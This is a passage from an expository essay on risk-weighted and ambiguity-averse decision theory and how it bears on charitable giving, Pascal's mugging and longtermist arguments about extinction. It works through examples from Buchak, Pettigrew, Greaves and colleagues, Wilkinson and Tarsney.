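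A more serious limit is that the comparison assumes we know which outcome is worst. If humanity's long future could turn out worse than extinction, preventing extinction is no longer purely insurance against the worst outcome. Pettigrew argues in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* that risk-sensitive theories sometimes recommend hastening extinction.

### When the probabilities are unknown

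On Buchak's analysis, dislike of risk does not explain why many donors would choose the steady programme, although they often give it as their reason. Donors who avoid risk should prefer the insurance, and those who seek it should prefer the ticket. Only ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, can make the steady programme the first choice.

She models it with a rule called α-maximin. The donor calculates an option's expected utility under each probability assignment she considers reasonable, then gives weight α to the highest result and 1 − α to the lowest. She is ambiguity-averse if α is below 0.5. Suppose a donation might cut the chance of catastrophe by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Its expected utility is then between 0.5 and 1.5, and with α = 0.25 the donor values it at 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.75. A lottery ticket with the same range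 of expected utilities is also worth 0.75, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the benefit comes in good states or bad ones. The steady programme has no ambiguity and is still worth 1.

If a donor is averse to both risk and ambiguity, risk aversion favours insurance while ambiguity aversion counts against it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.02, the donation might remove all of it or none, and r(p) = p². The risk-weighted gain from insurance is then between 0 and 3.96, compared with 0.98 from the steady programme. The donor ranks the steady programme first only if α, the weight on the best case, is below about 0.25, so moderate ambiguity aversion is not enough to make the donor prefer it.

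Ambiguity aversion has the same weakness against a mugger as risk avoidance does. Suppose Pascal has ordinary utilities and thinks the probability that the mugger will keep his word is somewhere between 0 and 10⁻¹⁰. With α = 0.5, he gives in to promises and threats above 2 × 10¹⁰. With α = 0.25, he refuses promises up to 4 × 10¹⁰ but gives in to threats above 1.3 × 10¹⁰.

Buchak's result about the steady programme covers risk functions that are convex throughout, concave throughout or linear. She remarks that a common risk profile is S-shaped and makes people risk-inclined about small probabilities, which favours existential lottery tickets. One S-shaped function is r(p) = 2p − 3p² + 2p³, which is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. It roughly doubles the weight of any rare extreme outcome, good or bad. In the worked case, the insurance and the ticket would each gain 1.97 and the steady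 programme 0.99. Someone with this profile is easier to mug than an expected utility maximiser, whether the mugger promises or threatens.

The result reverses if the risk function has the opposite shape. With r(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which is flat near both ends, the steady programme gains 1.01 and each of the others gains 0.03. This function is strictly increasing, as Buchak requires, and it involves no ambiguity. So an attitude to risk can justify choosing the sure thing, but only if it disregards rare extremes in both directions. Such an attitude resembles tail discounting but is milder, and it is quite different from caution about bad outcomes.

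### Splitting donations

Risk avoidance also bears on whether to give to more than one charity. In Buchak's example, a donor can give $200 to one of two charities or split it between them. Each $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on how effective the charity is, and a charity's second $100 does as much good as its first. An expected utility maximiser gives all the money to the charity more likely to be effective, or is indifferent between splitting it and giving it all to one if the chances are equal.

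Suppose each charity has an even chance of being effective. With r(p) = p², giving everything to one of them is worth 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5. Splitting is worth 2.625 if the charities' successes are independent, and a certain 3 if exactly one of them must be effective. A risk-avoidant donor will therefore split even when one charity is slightly better on average. Buchak thinks charities are fairly often opposed in this way. For example, two medical research programmes may rely on rival accounts of what causes a disease, or one charity may lengthen lives and another improve their quality, with the donor unsure which matters more.

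Ambiguity aversion can also favour splitting if the unknown probabilities constrain each other. For example, a donor might know that one charity has a 0.25 chance of being effective and the other a 0.75 chance, but not which is which. Each charity is ambiguous on its own, but a split gift has an expected value of exactly 3.

These results assume that nothing else in the world is uncertain. Once the donor takes account of the wider world, Buchak finds three situations in which a risk-avoidant donor may give everything to one charity:

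- One charity insures against a danger that already exists. If its vitamins work against a disease that may be present in the population, they do the most good exactly when things are otherwise worst.
- One charity has a higher expected value and the background uncertainty is large enough and of the right kind. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant, and then every risk-weighted agent must prefer it.
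- Other donors have already put much more money into one charity. Giving everything to the other one hedges the bet they are making together.

The last two cases are probably common for small donors, whose gifts are tiny beside everything else that affects the world. Buchak replies that splitting is still right for donors who together give enough to outweigh the background. It is also still right for someone who cares only about the difference her own money makes, because she ignores the background, though her risk aversion is of a different kind.

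### Rethink Priorities' models

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), by Laura Duffy, applies both kinds of risk aversion to estimates for actual and hypothetical charities. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that advises donors. One model in the paper uses Buchak's formula to rank eight states of the world, which differ in whether hens are sentient and suffering, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. Another applies the same formula to the difference a donation makes, so the bad outcomes are those in which the money achieves nothing or does harm. A third applies weighted-linear utility to that difference, and other calculations add ambiguity aversion.

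The programmes include the Against Malaria Foundation, campaigns to free hens from cages, and a hypothetical scheme to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms. They also include two kinds of existential-risk project, one riskier than the other. The riskier kind has a higher expected value, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy evaluated each kind twice, once assuming that its benefits last 100 to 1,000 years and once assuming that they last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

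The scores below are powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000, where a unit is roughly a year of healthy human life. A negative score means the donation is worse than doing nothing. The units change between columns, so comparisons work best within a column.

| Programme | No risk aversion | REU over states of the world | The same, with strong ambiguity aversion | REU over the difference made |
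|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project, long benefits | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, long benefits | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Risky existential-risk project, short benefits | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, short benefits | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Shrimp ammonia scheme | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

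Under Buchak's own theory, the existential-risk projects with long-lasting benefits still rank highest, but their value falls somewhat relative to the malaria charity. The models therefore do not reproduce her example, in which risk avoidance makes insurance more valuable. One possible reason is that the bad states include vast animal suffering as well as catastrophe. Rethink Priorities finds that this suffering is probably large enough that risk avoidance raises the relative value of cage-free campaigns.

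Even a slight aversion to making no difference has a much larger effect. An expected value maximiser would give up saving 10 people for certain for a chance of saving 1,000 if that chance were above 1 per cent. In Duffy's model, someone who needs at least 3 per cent would fund none of the existential-risk projects. That degree of caution, which corresponds to r(p) = p¹·³¹, is not unusual, and someone with r(p) = p² would need 10 per cent.

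The possibility of backfiring explains most of this. A donor who only doubted that her money would help might value a project at close to zero, but not below it. But suppose a donation has a chance of 0.55 in a million of preventing a catastrophe and 0.45 in a million of causing one. The risk function shrinks the first probability and enlarges the second, as it does with promises and threats, and even r(p) = p¹·⁰⁵ makes the donation's overall value negative. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.1 in a million, the value stays positive until the exponent reaches about 1.15.

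In a follow-up, Rethink Priorities (2023) tested twelve hypothetical $100 million projects, counting only benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years. Projects with a 45 per cent chance of increasing the risk, if they had any effect, became worse than doing nothing under slight difference-making risk aversion. Projects with a 90 per cent chance of reducing it could remain better than doing nothing under small to moderate levels of this risk aversion.

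Many of the inputs to both studies are guesses, such as how likely a project is to backfire and how much a hen can suffer compared with a human, so the rankings are weak evidence about where to give. The reversals between columns are better evidence of how the attitude to risk affects the rankings, because the inputs are the same in every column.

### Two kinds of caution

The two kinds of donor disagree because they treat different outcomes as bad. In the worked case above, the insurance was worth 1.99 because it improved the worst state of the world. If a donor instead looks at the difference the insurance makes, it has a 0.01 chance of achieving 100 and a 0.99 chance of achieving nothing. With r(p) = p², it is then worth 0.01, the same as the lottery ticket, while the steady programme is still worth 0.99. Such a donor has no special reason to prevent catastrophes, since most attempts to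 prevent them make no difference.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, suspect that this is what many donors have in mind when they cite risk as a reason to split their gifts or to avoid funding work on extinction. They argue that it cannot be an expression of pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one act to another exactly when it is better. In one of their examples, a coin toss determines how good the world will be:

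| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

If *x* is above zero, B is better by stochastic dominance, because both options give an even chance of 10 and B's other outcome is better than A's. But A always makes a difference of 10, while B makes no difference on heads. A difference-making donor with r(p) = p² therefore prefers A unless *x* is more than 20, which violates stochastic dominance when *x* is between 0 and 20. Barrett's rule of ignoring tiny chances of making a difference led to the same kind of violation.

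Several such donors can also produce a worse outcome together than they could have. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who can each take a safe option that saves two lives but does a small harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky options are linked so that if both people choose them, exactly one succeeds, which saves four lives for certain and does no harm. But each dislikes the risk of personally saving nobody, so both choose the safe option. With r(p) = p², they do so even if each harm is almost as bad as losing one life.

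The same problem arises for one person over time. Suppose a donor with r(p) = p² repeatedly chooses between saving 5 lives for certain and a 10 per cent chance of saving 100. If she judges each gamble alone, it is worth 1 life to her, so she always chooses the 5 and saves 500 over 100 decisions. But 100 independent gambles judged as a package are worth about 830 lives to her. There is no obvious reason to assess the difference made by one gift rather than by a lifetime's giving, or by one person rather than by a whole community.

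Difference-making risk aversion also has to single out one option as doing nothing. Almost any act has unpredictable side effects, such as changing when and where accidents happen. Suppose that an accident that does 1 unit of harm has a 50% chance of happening whether or not a donor acts, but her acting is certain to either prevent it or cause it. Acting then makes a difference of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a donor with r(p) = p² values it at −0.5, although the world is no more dangerous if she acts. With enough side effects like this, she would hardly ever act.

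The choice of baseline also determines how she responds to a mugger's threat. If refusing to pay counts as doing nothing, paying is a long shot at preventing a loss, so with r(p) = p² she pays only if the threatened loss exceeds 1/q². She then resists threats as firmly as promises, which Buchak's agent cannot do. If handing over the wallet counts as doing nothing, refusing risks causing the loss, and she pays once the threatened loss exceeds about 1/(2q). This protection is weak because it depends on how someone describes the choice.

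Greaves and colleagues stop short of calling these preferences immoral, and they consider whether a wish for a more meaningful life could explain them. The preferences can also be defended as a practical rule of thumb. A donor usually knows far more about what her gift will change than about how good the world will be overall, so she might look only at the change. This is reasonable when the gift's success has little to do with how the rest of the world is faring. It is least reasonable for gifts meant to prevent catastrophes, which matter most in the states that would be worst without them.

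## Is it right to be risk-averse when doing good for others?

Even if a person may reasonably be cautious with her own welfare, she may not be justified in being equally cautious with other people's. In a 2019 essay on whether to give to more than one charity, James Snowden argues that risk aversion is unjustified in altruistic choices, even if it is rational in self-interested ones. The following example, which is not Snowden's, shows the appeal of this view. A donor can either save 49 of 100 villagers, picked at random, or pay for a treatment that has a 50 per cent chance of saving all 100 and otherwise saves nobody. If her risk function is r(p) = p², she values the treatment at 25 lives, so she saves the 49. But each villager has a 49 per cent chance of surviving under that choice and a 50 per cent chance with the treatment, so all of them would choose the treatment, however risk-averse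 they are.

### Borrowing someone else's attitude to risk

Buchak thinks that morality often requires caution on other people's behalf. Under her Risk Principle, from a 2017 article, we should use the other person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume he has the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, recounts her main example. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him with moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks we should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

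Buchak also suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is still reasonable, but close to the limit. This weighting means r(0.5) = 1/6, which corresponds to a power function of about r(p) = p²·⁵⁸. Suppose that no pain has utility 10, mild pain 7, moderate pain 5 and intense pain 0, and that the chance of a pulled muscle is 0.25. Heat then has an expected utility of 7.5 and ice 5.5. With Buchak's weighting, heat has a risk-weighted expected utility of about 4.8 and ice 5.1, so the principle recommends ice.

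In 2019 Buchak extended the idea to choices that mainly affect a large group of future people. We don't know their attitudes to risk, so she thinks we should choose very cautiously for them, and she uses this to defend strong action on climate change. She has continued to write about taking risks for others, including in 2026.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, thinks the Risk Principle is on the right track but too strict. It would forbid taking a risk for an acquaintance even if there were only a one in a million chance that he would object. Pettigrew would instead average the attitudes that the affected people have or might have, giving extra weight to the more risk-averse, and would do so only when the choice might harm someone. He imagines eight roped climbers below a dangerous stretch. They agree on how good reaching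 the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three would rather turn back and five would rather go on. The leader has no time to consult them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that the climbers' attitudes to risk explain this. The leader may instead have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, whatever the patient's attitude to risk. They add that if a person's attitude to risk is only a judgment about how to pursue their own goals, as Buchak holds, it is unclear why anyone else should adopt it, except as that person's representative.

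### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew's main argument starts from total utilitarianism, which measures the goodness of an outcome by the total happiness in it minus the total suffering. One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The two long futures at the extremes each contain ten billion people at a time for a billion years. The version published in 2024 uses the same figures:

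| Future | Utility | Current probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 0.99 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction less likely, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Either gift changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. (Pettigrew's text says one in 10,000, but his formulas use one in 100,000.) A long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one, so preventing extinction raises expected utility by about a billion units.

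Pettigrew finds that the ranking reverses for an agent with r(p) = pᵏ and *k* above 1.5. She should then prefer the Quiet End Foundation to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the Happy Future Fund. Working through his formula puts the exact crossover at about 1.41. The next table shows what a gift to the Happy Future Fund achieves, in millions of units:

| Risk function | From the long happy future | From the long miserable future | From the middling future | Total |
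|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | +1,010 | −10 | +1 | +1,001 |
| r(p) = p¹·⁵ | +4.8 | −15.2 | +1.5 | −8.9 |
| r(p) = p² | +0.02 | −20.2 | +2.0 | −18.2 |

When *k* is 1.5, the weight of the long happy future falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, because it is a rare best outcome. The weight of the long miserable future rises from 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, because it is a rare worst outcome. The same asymmetry made Pascal resist promises and give in to threats, and it doesn't require unusual caution. Someone with *k* = 1.6 would choose 35 happy lives for certain over an even chance of 100, and Buchak's limit is far higher.

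In Buchak's example, preventing extinction only insured against the worst outcome, but here survival could lead to something worse than extinction. If the long miserable future were impossible, preventing extinction would only move probability from the worst outcome to better ones, so it would be the better choice under every risk function.

Pettigrew also draws a stronger conclusion from his principle about other people's attitudes. Most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a risk-neutral donor should choose as a risk-averse person would and support the Quiet End Foundation.

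Pettigrew presents all of this as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve it. He says the conclusions seem wrong to him but he cannot find the mistake, and in the published version (2024) he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

### How much depends on the miserable future

Pettigrew varied several of his assumptions and found that the reversal holds whatever the current probability of extinction, provided *k* is at least 1.5. It is more sensitive to the value of the long happy future. If art, science and other achievements make that future better without making the miserable one worse, someone with *k* = 1.5 again prefers preventing extinction once those achievements multiply the happy future's value by about 2.5. With *k* = 1.6, they must multiply it by about 8.5.

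When Pettigrew posted the argument online, one commenter asked what would happen if the long miserable future were a thousand or a million times less likely. The commenter found even a probability of one in ten million hard to believe, because people with miserable lives could end them, and a regime powerful enough to stop them could just as easily make them happy. Pettigrew replied that many people go on living when their lives are not worth living, and that greater risk aversion can make up for a lower probability. But in his model, it would take far more risk aversion. If the miserable future has a probability of one in ten billion, the ranking reverses only when *k* is above about 458, because at lower values the small gain from the middling future outweighs the danger. The argument therefore needs a fairly substantial chance of a future as bad as the best one is good.

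The same commenter objected that most people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a one in ten million risk. Buchak's theory draws much of its support from ordinary judgments about risk, so this conflict with them should count heavily against it. Pettigrew replied that maximising expected utility also leads to strange choices about the long term, such as letting a million people die to make a billion-year future very slightly more likely. This is a fair defence of Buchak's theory, but total utilitarianism remains suspect, since both strange choices depend on it.

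Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object on more practical grounds that a donor who fears a long miserable future could work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, reducing the probability of a miserable future by a given amount is better if it makes good futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They also doubt that humanity would ever end voluntarily. Realistic ways of hastening extinction would involve violence, and would probably make a miserable future more likely as well.

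They also show that risk avoidance handles such dangers oddly. Suppose that civilisations on Earth and on another planet will both become utopias, with probability 0.7, or both become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², each planet is a gamble worth −2, so humanity would choose extinction. If it delays its extinction, there is an even chance that it will learn how to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Yet going extinct now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5. Waiting is worth less because, although it might remove a gamble that the agent considers unacceptable, it takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

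### Whose risk is it?

Pettigrew's stronger conclusion depends on respect for other people's attitudes to risk. One commenter, Alejandro, objected that a total utilitarian has no reason to show such respect for its own sake. He argued that a risk-neutral utilitarian leader should go on if that would produce more happiness on average, unless the other climbers' annoyance would outweigh the gain. Pettigrew answered that attitudes to risk resemble preferences more than beliefs about morality, so the leader cannot dismiss them as mistaken. But he admitted that he did not know how to settle the question.

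Mogensen shows why utilitarianism is hard to combine with risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each have the risk function r(p) = p². They can each have a welfare of 5, or someone can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss raises total welfare from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so a utilitarian should choose it. But r(1/2) = 1/4, so each person values an even chance of 11 at only 2.75 and would refuse the toss. The sum of their risk-weighted expected utilities is 5.5 with the toss and 10 without it.

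Pettigrew had anticipated such conflicts, and replied that any plausible decision theory that aims at total welfare will overrule people's unanimous wishes, because doing so is certain to make the total higher. He blamed the conflict on people having different attitudes to risk, but the philosopher Jacob Nebel pointed out in the online discussion that it can arise when everyone has the same attitude, as it does here. Mogensen's complaint is only that nobody can justify the coin toss as a way of respecting these two people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew's method has the same fault, because it adds up everyone's welfare before applying a shared risk function to the total.

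A donor could instead calculate each person's risk-weighted expected utility and add up the results. In the village, a donor using this method would choose the treatment, since each villager prefers it. But the method fails when the choice affects who will exist. Mogensen argues that someone who might never exist has no level of welfare in outcomes where she doesn't exist, so her risk-weighted expected utility is undefined.

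One repair is to calculate each person's value on the assumption that a particular population exists, and then to apply the risk function again across the possible populations. Mogensen tests this on two gambles, G and H, with three equally likely states:

| Person's welfare | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Never exists in G; 1 in H |

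H differs from G only in that Csaba exists in state 3, with a life worth living. In G, each state has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, and the gamble is worth 6.67. In H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so the method treats those states as a single event in which each person faces a coin toss. These coin tosses are worth 2.5, 2.5 and 0.25, which add up to 5.25. H as a whole is worth only about 4.56, so adding a good life has made the gamble worse.

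Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise the further difficulty that our choices can affect future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a child born to a couple now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up risk-averse. A different child, born ten years later, would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. By the first child's standards the couple should wait, and by the second child's they should not, so whatever they do is wrong by the standards of the child they have.

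These objections seriously weaken the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people. They weaken Pettigrew's first conclusion less, because it is about a utilitarian who applies her own risk function to the total.

### Many choices at once

Another argument is that an altruist's attitude to risk will hardly ever matter in practice. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that each moral choice belongs to a long series, and that all but the most risk-averse agents would want us to maximise expected value throughout it.

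Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, examines this argument with a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1 per cent chance of curing 101. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth about 0.01 cures, so a donor who faces the choice once takes the sure cure. But over enough independent gambles, the average will almost certainly be close to 1.01 cures per gamble. If she faces enough of these choices and judges whole plans instead of single choices, she will prefer to gamble every time. Wilkinson proves that this happens for any continuous risk function whenever one option has a higher expected value than the other.

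The number of repetitions needed varies enormously. In this example it is about 320,000, because the gamble is only 1 per cent better on average. Wilkinson says that 11 are enough, but that must be a slip. After 11 gambles there is still a 90 per cent chance of having cured nobody, and together they are worth about 1.1 cures under Buchak's formula, compared with 11 for certain. Eleven would be enough if the choice were between saving 5 lives for certain and a 10 per cent chance of saving 100.

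Wilkinson concludes that risk aversion survives. The rules can still disagree when the stakes are very high, when the agent is very risk-averse, or when the options have equal expected values. They can also disagree near the end of the agent's life if she judges each choice in light of what she will do later instead of following a plan. The right theory matters most in choices that few people ever face, such as whether to start a war or how to spend a fortune.

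The mugging is an extreme case of this kind. With r(p) = p², a plan of always paying would be worthwhile only if Pascal expected about 10¹⁴ independent offers like Bostrom's (each a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days), which is more than anyone will receive.

Uncertainty about the rest of the world can have the same effect as repetition. Tarsney's result about stochastic dominance applies when there is enough of this uncertainty and very good and very bad background outcomes do not become rare too quickly. For example, the value of the rest of the world might follow a Laplace distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls off exponentially on both sides, more slowly when its scale ρ is larger. A 50% chance of gaining 3 then stochastically dominates a sure gain of 1 if ρ is at least about 2.08.

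Long shots need far more background uncertainty, so Tarsney thinks agents may often refuse Pascal's mugger. In the Laplace case, giving up one happy day raises the probability that Pascal will end up below any very low level of welfare by a proportion of about 1/ρ. The mugger's promise lowers this probability by a proportion of at most *p*, however much he offers. So paying can be dominant only if ρ is at least about 1/*p*, or 10¹⁶ days for Bostrom's Pascal.

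If Pascal cares only about his own life, his background uncertainty is perhaps tens of thousands of days, which is too small to make a practical difference. An altruist who cares about everyone's welfare is probably uncertain about the world's future happiness by much more than 10¹⁶ days, which eight billion people would live through in about 3,400 years. If her uncertainty has the right shape, then under every version of Buchak's theory she should accept an offer of 10¹⁸ happy days at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Risk avoidance would let her refuse only offers with much smaller probabilities. At a probability of 10⁻³⁰, for example, she would not have to pay unless her background uncertainty had a scale of at least about 10³⁰ days.

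The same effect could undo Pettigrew's reversal. His four futures cover only humanity, but a total utilitarian also counts happiness and suffering elsewhere in the universe, and may be uncertain how much there is. If that uncertainty is independent of our future and much larger than 10¹⁹ units, a risk-averse donor should rank the two charities almost as an expected utility maximiser does, and give to the Happy Future Fund.
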